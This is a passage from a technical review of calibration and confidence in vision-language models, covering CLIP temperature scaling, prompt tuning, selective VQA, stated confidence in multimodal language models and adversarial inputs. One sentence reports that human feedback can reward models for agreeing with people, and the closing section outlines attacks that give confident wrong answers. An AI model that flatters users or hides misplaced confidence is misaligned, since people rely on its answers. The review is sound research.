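| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.870 |
| 1.57 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.802 |
| 3 | 53% | 27% | 20% | 0.865 |

The loss is lowest at a temperature of about 1.57, where confidence matches accuracy. For CLIP, this is the same as reducing the logit scale from 100 to about 64.

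Temperature scaling applies the same *T* to every image, even though scores differ between images. This can correct a model that is too confident on average, but if the model is overconfident about animals and underconfident about vehicles, no single *T* can correct both.

### Is CLIP well calibrated?

The favourable view of CLIP's calibration goes back to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, in which Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers. They found CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy" on ImageNet, but their main comparison includes only two versions of it, both from OpenAI. Later papers cite this result as evidence for the broader claim that CLIP is better calibrated than models trained on ImageNet. Vision transformers pretrained on labelled images were also well calibrated in that comparison, and they were more accurate.

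Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*. They tested nine zero-shot models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, which has 397 scene classes, and averaged the ECEs. The models were trained on LAION, an open web collection, or on two much smaller datasets. The last two columns give the ECE after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on ImageNet and on the evaluation dataset, respectively.

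| Image encoder | Image-text pairs | Unchanged | ImageNet temperature | Own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
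| ResNet-50 | 15 million | 26.7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 million | 26.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

These results do not really contradict the earlier ones, because Levine and colleagues asked whether CLIP's confidence is accurate, while Minderer and colleagues asked how its calibration ranks among models of similar accuracy. In addition, none of the nine models Levine and colleagues tested comes from OpenAI, and their study included no ImageNet-trained classifier for comparison.

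Part of the dispute is over what counts as well calibrated. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes OpenAI's CLIP as almost perfectly calibrated on photographs of cars. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 3.3% for zero-shot CLIP on cars. That is about the same as the ECE of the best model in the table, which Levine and colleagues count as miscalibrated.

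But calibration depends on the pretraining data. Tu, Deng and Gedeon compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. Models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs formed one cluster and those trained on LAION another, and models of similar accuracy could differ considerably in calibration. CLIP models trained on a LAION subset of 80 million pairs were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The favourable result of 2021 thus depends on one company's dataset. In the table, too, every encoder tested with both LAION sets has a lower ECE with the larger one. The two models trained on the fewest pairs have ECEs of about 27%. A small dataset is easier to memorize, which would encourage the overconfidence Guo and colleagues described, but those two models also have a different architecture.

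Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 image-text models, including CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP, in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*. Before temperature scaling, some ImageNet classifiers had lower ECEs than the image-text models. The researchers then fitted a temperature for each model on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the other half, on artistic renditions and on sketches. The average ECE of the image-text models fell to 5%, while that of the ImageNet classifiers rose to 15%.

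CLIP-style models often seem to be overconfident or underconfident as released, but in a consistent way that one number can largely correct. The studies used different numbers of ECE bins (10, 15 or 100), but this difference cannot explain gaps as large as 5% against 15%, or 4% against 27%.

### Does image-text pretraining make the difference?

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) came closest to isolating the effect of CLIP training on calibration. It compared CLIP and label-trained versions of two architectures, a transformer and a modern convolutional network, each with about 88 million parameters. The CLIP versions were overconfident on both ImageNet and artistic renditions of its classes, and the label-trained versions had lower expected calibration error (ECE) on both.

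CLIP's lower accuracy on ImageNet, about 67% against 85.5%, could explain its worse calibration there, but not on the renditions, where CLIP was more accurate. Vishniakov and colleagues suspect that the training data and the training objective are responsible. They also think their result differs from that of Minderer and colleagues because they used CLIP models trained on LAION instead of OpenAI's CLIP models.

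Their experiment compares models of the same architecture and size, but the training data differ. The label-trained models were pretrained on about 14 million ImageNet photographs and then trained on the test classes, while CLIP was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web and had no further training on those classes. They also compared the models without temperature scaling, so fitting a single temperature may remove CLIP's disadvantage.

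The amount of pretraining data alone had little effect on calibration in Minderer and colleagues' experiments with labelled images. One network had an ECE of 1.85% after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. But more image-text pairs seemed to improve calibration in Levine and colleagues' table. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to text. Minderer and colleagues also found that networks pretrained on social media images with hashtags, a crude form of text, were worse calibrated for their accuracy than similar networks trained with proper labels.

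None of these studies separates the effect of image-text pretraining from the effects of both model size and training data. Doing so would require pretraining one architecture on the same images with captions, with labels and with neither, then adapting each model to the task in the same way.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Temperature scaling made the ImageNet classifiers worse calibrated on sketches, probably because many of them are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports this underconfidence in recent models and finds that their ECE is lower under distribution shift, while the ECE of older, overconfident models rises. Minderer and colleagues had explained the effect in 2021. Shift usually makes models overconfident, but a model that starts out underconfident has some margin before that happens. Fitting a temperature on ImageNet removes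 this margin, so the shift to sketches then makes the model overconfident.

An underconfident model can therefore look well calibrated at one level of shift but be badly calibrated when there is less shift or none. Minderer and colleagues traced the underconfidence in one family of networks to label smoothing, a training method that moves a little of the target probability from the right class to all the others. Training without label smoothing and then fitting a temperature gave lower ECEs at every severity of image corruption.

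For CLIP, by contrast, a temperature fitted on one dataset usually works on others. Levine and colleagues found that the best temperature for a given model was nearly the same across prompts and datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes, about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. Tu and colleagues fitted temperatures on CIFAR-10's ten classes and still lowered the ECE on sketches and renditions of ImageNet's classes. About 40 to 50 labelled images were enough to fit the temperature. Synthetic images also worked, with one per class lowering the average ECE on sketches from 17% to 7%.

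This may be because zero-shot CLIP was never trained on ImageNet's labels, so ImageNet is not unusually easy for it. Its confidence on ImageNet would then be a better guide to its confidence elsewhere. This helps in practice because developers rarely have labelled images from every place where people will use the model.

Not every large pretrained model has this advantage. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures for models pretrained on satellite data, using clean images, and then added clouds. In one case, temperature scaling changed the ECE from 40.0% to 40.3%. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* reports good results for pretrained classifiers, drawing on 420 trained models, but it covers pretraining in general rather than the contribution of text.

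### What fine-tuning and prompt tuning do

Developers often adapt CLIP to their own classes, and the good results for zero-shot CLIP do not necessarily apply to the adapted models. Tu, Deng and Gedeon included 32 CLIP models whose image encoders had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. For models without temperature scaling, they describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but also write that fine-tuning tended to improve both. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports that few fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts. The results are clearer after temperature scaling, when zero-shot models were better calibrated than fine-tuned models of similar accuracy.

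Prompt tuning leaves the encoders unchanged. CoOp, the best-known method, replaces words such as "a photo of a" with vectors that it learns from a few labelled images per class. The usual evaluation splits a dataset's classes in half, tunes the prompt on one half (the base classes) and tests it on both. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* found that, on images of cars, CoOp stayed well calibrated on base classes but became overconfident on new ones. KgCoOp, a variant with an added constraint, was well calibrated on new classes but underconfident on base classes.

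Prompt tuning can make calibration much worse on new classes. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, CoOp raised the average ECE on new classes from 4.4% to 12.5% over 11 datasets. On types of aircraft, ECE rose from 6.6% to 30.4%. Average accuracy on new classes fell from 74.3% to 68.3%, but the model's confidence did not fall. If confidence had stayed the same, the drop in accuracy could account for most of the increase in average ECE.

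Ordinary temperature scaling lowers the average only to 9.5%, while DAC, a more specialized correction, lowers it to 7.0%. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) points to a reason temperature scaling falls short. Across seven tuning methods and 11 datasets, tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones, so a temperature fitted on the base classes raises confidence everywhere, including on the new classes, where it was already too high.

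*M-PFT* (2026) attributes the overconfidence on new classes to drift in the tuned text vectors, which move away from their zero-shot positions and distort the boundaries between classes. To correct this, it widens the angles between the vectors of different classes.

### Tuning on the test image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) needs no labels. As *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, it adjusts the prompt separately for each test image so as to minimize the entropy of the prediction,

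$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_k p(k)\,\log p(k)$$

where *p*(*k*) is the probability of class *k*. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability. TPT thus makes CLIP more certain by design, and it has no way of knowing whether the answer is right. In the kitchen example it would push the 84% towards 100%, even for the three photographs that show other rooms.

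In *A-TPT* (2025), TPT raised average accuracy on ten datasets from 61.2% to 64.5% and average ECE from 7.0% to 12.1%. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports averages over four shifted versions of ImageNet for TPT and for TPS, another method that adapts CLIP during testing:

| | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, zero-shot reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2 | 5.0 | | |
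| TPT | 59.8 | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| TPS | 63.2 | 28.5 | 14.1 | 8.2 |

TPS raises accuracy by six points, but its confidence becomes a very poor guide to whether a prediction is correct. The last column shows the paper's correction, which moves each adapted prediction's uncertainty back towards that of zero-shot CLIP. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so it keeps the gain in accuracy. It also removes most of the added calibration error, though neither method ends up better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP. On artistic renditions, ordinary temperature scaling worked better for TPT, giving an ECE of 1.6%, compared with 3.2% for the paper's correction.

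Other fixes change the tuning itself. C-TPT and O-TPT push the text vectors of different classes apart, because wider spread tends to go with lower calibration error. In *A-TPT*'s comparison, C-TPT brought the average ECE back to 7.4% and kept the accuracy. *A-TPT* and *SoC* refine this approach. *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* instead prepares a better starting prompt, and *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) changes what the tuning minimizes.

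*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) argues that existing methods often lower the ECE but reduce accuracy. Its own method only rescales the scores, again with zero-shot CLIP as the reference. Methods that only rescale scores are the safer choice because they cannot change the model's answers. Most of the evidence for each method comes from the paper that proposes it, so small differences between their results deserve little weight.

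### Uncertainty about the similarities themselves

A single temperature lowers confidence equally for familiar and unfamiliar images. BayesVLM, which Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, developed, adjusts it image by image without retraining. It treats the last layer of each encoder as uncertain and estimates how far that layer's parameters could vary and still fit a sample of 327,000 image-text pairs. Each image and text then has a range of possible vectors, with a mean μ and a variance σ² for every entry. The expected similarity between an image vector *g* and a text vector *h* is approximately

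$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(g,h)] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\mu_{g,i}^2+\sigma_{g,i}^2\right)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\mu_{h,i}^2+\sigma_{h,i}^2\right)}}$$

With zero variance, this is the ordinary cosine. Variance makes the denominator larger and the similarity smaller. An uncertain image vector shrinks the similarities to all classes by the same factor, so it acts like a temperature for that one image. If the factor were 0.8 for the kitchen photograph, the scores would be 21.6, 20 and 19.2, and the confidence would fall from 84% to 77%. The method also uses the variance of the similarity to compute the final probabilities.

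Baumann and colleagues tested BayesVLM on seven datasets with a ViT-B/32 model. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.2% for plain CLIP, 3.8% with a temperature fitted on ImageNet and 2.3% with BayesVLM. On photographs of food, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 3.9% to 4.7%, while BayesVLM lowered it to 1.7%. Accuracy hardly changed, and BayesVLM added less than 5% to the running time. But on a measure based on the probability given to the correct class, BayesVLM was only about as good as temperature scaling. Its overall advantage is therefore smaller than its advantage in ECE, and one well-chosen temperature may be enough for many uses.

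In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) replace the single probability with a range. They raise or lower a class's score until the model fits its training data worse by a set amount, and report the lowest and highest probabilities the class reaches. For the kitchen photograph, the output might be "between 60% and 90%" instead of "84%". The method works on an already trained CLIP or SigLIP model without retraining. A wide range shows that the data do not determine the probability precisely, which a single probability cannot show even when it is well calibrated on average.

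## Confidence and abstention in models that answer questions

A VQA model that is unsure of its answer could decline to give one. For a blind user who cannot check the answer against the photograph, this is often better than a guess. In selective prediction, the model gives its answer if its confidence reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the model answers question *i* and 0 when it abstains, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the mark its answer would earn, then over *n* questions

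$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i (1-a_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

The model in the earlier ECE example has a risk of 29% if it answers all 100 questions. With a threshold of 0.8, it gives only its 60 most confident answers, of which 45 are right, so its risk is 25%. Risk falls by only four percentage points, a small improvement for leaving 40% of the questions unanswered.

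### Calibration and ranking

Abstention needs a confidence that ranks right answers above wrong ones, which calibration does not guarantee. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold makes it answer either all of the questions or none. A model can also rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving all of a calibrated model's confidences ruins its calibration but preserves their ranking, so halving the threshold as well withholds the same answers as before.

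A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If confidence is uninformative, the AUROC is 50%. The model in the ECE example has an AUROC of only 56%, which is why the threshold achieved so little.

### Four VQA models that may abstain

In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) compared Pythia, a task-specific model that improves on BUTD, with three models that have some image-text pretraining, though less than readers might expect from their names. The copy of ViLBERT they used was pretrained only on the images and questions in VQA v2's training set, and VisualBERT only on COCO captions. CLIP-ViL combines CLIP's image encoder with MoViE+MCAN, the model that AdVQA's workers attacked, and the researchers trained everything after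 the encoder from scratch on VQA questions.

The test used 106,000 questions from VQA v2. Each model's confidence was the highest probability it gave to any answer. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the ECE after vector scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but fits a separate correction for each candidate answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage at 1% risk | At 5% | At 10% | At 20% | ECE | ECE, corrected |
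|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 64.6 | 5.8 | 24.0 | 39.7 | 68.6 | 17.0 | 9.4 |
| ViLBERT | 67.5 | 7.5 | 28.6 | 46.7 | 77.4 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| VisualBERT | 68.4 | 6.9 | 30.3 | 49.2 | 79.3 | 14.6 | 11.7 |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.0 | 6.8 | 34.1 | 54.0 | 82.3 | 19.7 | 15.2 |

To keep errors down to 1%, every model has to answer less than 8% of the questions and abstain on the rest. With perfect abstention, the models could answer 60 to 66%.

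At 5% risk and above, the three pretrained models answer more questions than Pythia, but they are also more accurate. At 10% risk, all three gain 2.4 to 2.7 points of coverage for each point of accuracy above Pythia's, so higher accuracy could explain the whole gain. With only one task-specific model in the comparison, we can't tell how much coverage a more accurate one would have. At 1% risk, coverage no longer rises with accuracy, since CLIP-ViL is 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT but answers slightly fewer questions.

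The calibration results do not favor pretraining either. CLIP-ViL is the most accurate model but the worst calibrated. Pythia is worse calibrated than ViLBERT and VisualBERT before correction, but better calibrated than the other three models after it.

Two features of the measurement may inflate these errors. The ECE counts only the most common human answer as correct, although the usual VQA score gives credit for others. Also, the models, like BUTD, learned a separate score for each candidate answer, but their confidence comes from a softmax, which makes the candidates' probabilities sum to one. If "sunny" and "clear" both describe the weather, the softmax splits the probability between them.

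### A learned selector

Whitehead and colleagues got considerably more coverage from the same models by training a small extra network, the Selector, to predict the score each answer will earn. The Selector takes as input the VQA model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined, and the answer. They trained it on 86,000 questions that the VQA model had not trained on, and kept the VQA model frozen.

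At 1% risk, the Selector raised coverage from 6.8% to 15.7% for CLIP-ViL, from 7.5% to 11.3% for ViLBERT, from 6.9% to 10.7% for VisualBERT and from 5.8% to 8.3% for Pythia. At 20% risk, it raised coverage by 2.7 points for Pythia and by less than half a point for the others. CLIP-ViL gained the most at 1% risk and Pythia the least, so features from pretraining may carry more information about likely errors. But Pythia is also the least accurate of the four, and the Selector uses different kinds of representation from each model.

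In ablations with CLIP-ViL on a smaller set of questions, a Selector trained to predict an answer's exact mark reached 12.9% coverage at 1% risk, compared with 6.5% for one trained to predict only "right" or "wrong". A Selector given only the image or only the question had practically no coverage at that risk. Using the 86,000 questions to train CLIP-ViL itself raised its accuracy by 0.8 points, but coverage reached only 6.6%. When errors must be rare, the data were therefore much more useful for training the Selector.

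All of these coverages use the best threshold for the test questions, which a developer could not know in advance. This matters little as long as the test questions are similar to those used to choose the threshold. With VisualBERT, thresholds chosen on separate validation questions gave a risk within 0.26 points of the target.

### Abstention on shifted questions

In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) mixed AdVQA questions into the same test set and compared CLIP-ViL with OFA, a transformer pretrained at large scale. The table gives coverage at 1% risk, first with the model's own confidence and then with a selector.

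| Model | VQA v2: accuracy | Own confidence | Selector | With 10% AdVQA: accuracy | Own confidence | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL | 70.7 | 5.5 | 18.4 | 67.1 | 2.6 | 15.2 |
| OFA-Base | 75.2 | 14.9 | 27.7 | 72.0 | 1.7 | 21.6 |
| OFA-Large | 77.8 | 16.3 | 32.9 | 74.8 | 1.3 | 25.4 |

When one question in ten came from AdVQA, OFA-Large lost three points of accuracy and almost all of its coverage at 1% risk. At that level a model may make only one mistake per hundred answers, so a few very confident mistakes are enough to remove most of its coverage. OFA-Large also lost its lead over CLIP-ViL at 1% risk, although AdVQA's questions should have been harder for CLIP-ViL, which has the same architecture as the model that the workers attacked. At 5% risk OFA-Large was still ahead, with 44% coverage against CLIP-ViL's 26%.

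The selector in this table is the same kind of network as before, trained in a new way. A VQA model has partly memorized its training questions, so its accuracy on them does not show which ones are hard. Dancette and colleagues therefore split the training data into ten parts and trained ten models, each on nine of the parts. Each model answered the questions in the part it had not seen, and the selector was trained on the accuracy of those answers. The new method helped CLIP-ViL most. It raised coverage on ordinary questions to 18.4%, from 6.5% with a selector trained on CLIP-ViL's accuracy on its own training questions. For OFA-Base, coverage rose from 26.6% to 27.7%.

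The study also includes two models with nearly equal accuracy, the smallest OFA (71.3%) and CLIP-ViL (70.7%). With the same type of selector, OFA covered 19.7% of ordinary questions at 1% risk and 59.6% at 10% risk, while CLIP-ViL covered 18.4% and 57.4%. Pretraining the whole model instead of only its image encoder was therefore associated with a gain in coverage of one to three points. OFA's slightly higher accuracy would explain part of that gain.

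The selector only partly offset the harm from shifted questions. When AdVQA made up two thirds of the test, coverage at 5% risk was about 10% with the selector and below 2% without it. Training the selector on other unusual questions, from VizWiz and a dataset that requires outside knowledge, did not help. Thresholds chosen on ordinary questions also worked poorly on the mixed ones, and the models that did best on ordinary questions had the largest drops in performance.

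Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, changed how the VQA model itself is trained. Their method, Variational VQA, learns a mean and a variance for every parameter instead of a single value. To answer a question, they sample 64 versions of the model from these distributions and average their probabilities. The confidence used for abstention is this average minus the standard deviation, so disagreement between versions lowers the confidence.

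They tested the method on ViLT and BEiT-3, both pretrained transformers. On VQA v2, accuracy stayed about the same, and coverage at 1% risk rose from 10.6% to 19.7% for ViLT and from 32.2% to 37.1% for the large BEiT-3. ECE fell from 6.1% to 1.9% for ViLT and from 3.9% to 1.8% for BEiT-3. These ECE values are not comparable with Whitehead and colleagues' 15 to 20%, because the accuracy here includes VQA's partial marks. The method needs 64 passes through the model per question. With a single pass that uses only the means, ViLT's coverage was 13.3%.

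In the same experiments, two methods were equally well calibrated but differed in how well their confidence scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Dropout, which can also produce 64 versions of a model, gave ViLT the same ECE as Variational VQA (1.9%), but at a risk of 0.5% it covered only 10.4% of the questions, compared with 13.8% for Variational VQA.

Pretrained models of similar accuracy can also differ greatly in coverage. With ordinary training and abstention based on its own confidence, the large BEiT-3 answered 32% of the questions at 1% risk, about twice as many as OFA-Large, although BEiT-3 was less than one percentage point more accurate. This difference is larger than any these studies found between Pythia and models with image-text pretraining.

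### Three ways to get a confidence from a language model

Because multimodal language models write their answers out, researchers first have to decide what to treat as their confidence.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to the tokens it produced. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the probabilities of the available letters can be rescaled to sum to one. The method requires no extra model runs, but it works with a closed model only if the provider makes the probabilities available.

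Another option is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. This works with any model, including closed ones that don't give a learned selector access to their internal representations. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) is motivated by this lack of access and studies selective VQA for black-box models. However, generating repeated answers takes more compute, and free-form answers require a way to decide whether "a kitchen" and "it looks like a kitchen" agree. A model can also make the same mistake every time, which gives a wrong answer a high score.

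The last option is to ask the model for a confidence score. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), for example, the prompt tells the model to finish with its answer and a score such as 80%. A percentage is easy for users to understand, but the model generates it like any other text, and ordinary training does not ensure that it matches the probability that the answer is right.

In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in seven models. Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC, both in percent. MMBench is a general test of multimodal models, and MMStar is a harder one.

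| Model | MMBench, token | MMBench, stated | MMStar, token | MMStar, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.4 / 90.4 | 37.6 / 45.9 | 12.3 / 68.3 | 29.3 / 43.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.6 / 88.9 | 9.4 / 72.9 | 20.1 / 70.4 | 20.4 / 64.5 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 5.1 / 90.0 | 7.5 / 74.7 | 17.1 / 70.7 | 26.9 / 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 / 91.3 | 6.0 / 69.7 | 28.4 / 74.0 | 21.7 / 59.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.4 / 88.7 | 8.1 / 77.6 | 43.7 / 65.8 | 19.1 / 61.9 |

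Token probabilities ranked the answers better in every row, but stated confidence was better calibrated for the two GPT models. Token probabilities are therefore the better choice for a developer who wants GPT-4o to abstain, while stated confidence is better for a user who wants to read a percentage.

The advantage in ranking does not hold on every test. On MMMU-Pro, a difficult set of questions from many academic subjects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's AUROC was 57% with token probabilities and 72% with stated confidence. Its very poor results with stated confidence on the easier tests may be partly an artefact, because Dang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 50 whenever a model gave no usable number. It is unclear how often that happened.

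The paper reports an ECE of 55% for GPT-4o's token probabilities on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. This result is probably due to a fault in how the answers were read or scored, rather than to the difficulty of the task, which is the paper's explanation. The accompanying scores imply that GPT-4o answered only about 21% of the questions correctly, less than guessing among four options would achieve.

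Dang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of confidence, using labelled questions to fit the weights. This lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MMStar to 7.7%. But its AUROC fell slightly, from 74.0% to 72.9%, so, as with temperature scaling, better calibration did not improve abstention.

An average ECE can also hide a bias towards one answer. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) had Qwen3-VL-8B make 13,077 yes/no judgements about dialogues between people with different maps. When the model saw both maps, its ECE was 17% overall, but 9% where the right answer was "yes" and 40% where it was "no". This split shows where the errors fall, but it does not by itself show poor calibration, because part of it comes from grouping the questions by their right answer. If a perfectly calibrated model answers "yes" with 80% confidence, it is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second, so the gaps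 are 20 and 80 points.

### Task-specific and multimodal language models on the same dataset

None of these studies of multimodal language models includes a task-specific model. The closest comparison comes from two separate studies that used VQA v2. Pythia had an ECE of 17% in one, and in the other, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an ECE of 44%. Pythia could also abstain to some extent, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B was almost always certain, so there was no useful way to set a confidence threshold for abstaining.

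This is weak evidence that the older model is better calibrated. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 56% on these questions, while the older LLaVA-1.5 scored about 75% on VQA v2 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. Strict matching may have counted many correct but differently worded answers as wrong, which would inflate the ECE of a confident model. Question format also matters, since the same model's token probabilities had an ECE of 4% on MMBench's multiple-choice questions. A fair test would give both models the same questions and list of answers, and score their confidence in the same way.

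### Instruction tuning

Most people use language models that were trained further after pretraining. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. Both can worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six text-only models before and after instruction tuning. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 points and the ECE by 13.1. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE.

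*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists several likely causes of poor calibration. Models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Human feedback can reward models for agreeing with people. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing scores at least as well as abstaining.

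These results concern text and may not carry over fully to questions about images. Also, not every kind of fine-tuning harms calibration. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), three fine-tuned versions of a model had ECEs of 1.4 to 1.9% on MMBench, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning. On MMStar, they had ECEs of 5.3 to 9.3%, compared with 9.0%. These versions were trained on questions with shuffled options, which is very different from training a model to please users.

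### Training for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on the stated confidence. In RLCR, a method first developed for text, the model gives an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and receives

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

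$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The reward is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its actual confidence. The reward also grows with *p*, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and giving it a confidence of zero.

*EmoCaliber* (2025), a model that identifies the emotions in images, instead uses a logarithmic reward: log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for being right. The model again maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence, but the penalty for misplaced certainty has no limit. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 4.6, compared with just under 1 for the squared penalty in RLCR.

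*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) adapted RLCR to images. A multimodal model can misread an image or reason badly from a correct reading, so the method has the model state one confidence in its reading of the image and another in its reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is. For example, a visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 1 give 0.33 rather than 0.6.

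Xiao and colleagues had no labels for whether the model read each image correctly. As a substitute, they hid 80% of the image and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. If they hardly changed, the description probably did not come from the image. The method rewards high visual confidence when the probabilities depend strongly on the image and the model is sure of its words. Without this signal, asking for two confidences only reduced the ECE from 16.7% to 16.4%.

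Averaged over 13 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) after VL-Calibration than after RLCR (9.8% versus 16.7%). Its confidence scores also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 76% versus 69%, and its accuracy was 73% versus 70%.

The improvement over the untrained model is harder to judge. The tables give average ECEs of 42% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 40% for the 8B version, but the text gives 20% for the 8B version. Some individual figures also look impossible. The paper describes the 4B version as consistently overconfident, and the ECE of such a model can't exceed its error rate. But on one set of geometry problems, the 4B version has an error rate of 49% and an ECE of 77%.

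Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures from a set of visual mathematics problems and kept the text. A 4B model still stated an average confidence of 70%. Training it with RLCR lowered this to 53%, and training it with VL-Calibration lowered it to 22%. With the pictures, average confidence was 93% before this training, 94% after RLCR and 83% after VL-Calibration.

A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence ignores its reasoning on the question at hand. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of the extreme case, in which the confidence is constant. VL-Calibration's AUROC shows that it avoids this, but it could do so by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether stated confidence depends on the specific chain of reasoning the model wrote,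 using the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL. VL-Calibration lowered the ECE but did not strengthen this dependence. Its confidence may therefore be unreliable when a model makes a mistake on a type of question it usually answers correctly.

The measurements in this literature come mostly from open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and from GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about the leading closed models of late 2026. The models that have been tested still have particular difficulty with poor images. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that multimodal models often express high certainty in wrong answers based on degraded images.

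## Confidence under attack

Good calibration on ordinary inputs does not protect a user against inputs from an attacker. Calibration is an average over a collection of inputs, so it does not measure how reliable the model's confidence is on a photograph that someone altered to make the model fail.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 ordinary photographs, each with 95% confidence, and gets 950 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. An attacker then alters some photographs so that the model mislabels them all, also with 95% confidence. On the altered photographs alone, the ECE is 95%. But if they make up 1% of the model's inputs, the overall ECE is still below 1%, so someone who monitors only the average may not notice. Having the model abstain below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because any threshold that accepts its answers on the ordinary photographs also accepts its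 answers on the altered ones.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

Most attacks are meant only to cause a wrong answer, but that answer is often confident. PGD usually maximizes cross-entropy, which keeps growing after the answer has changed, so the attack keeps moving probability from the right answer to wrong ones. Xu and colleagues' targeted attacks on VQA models also produced confident wrong answers.

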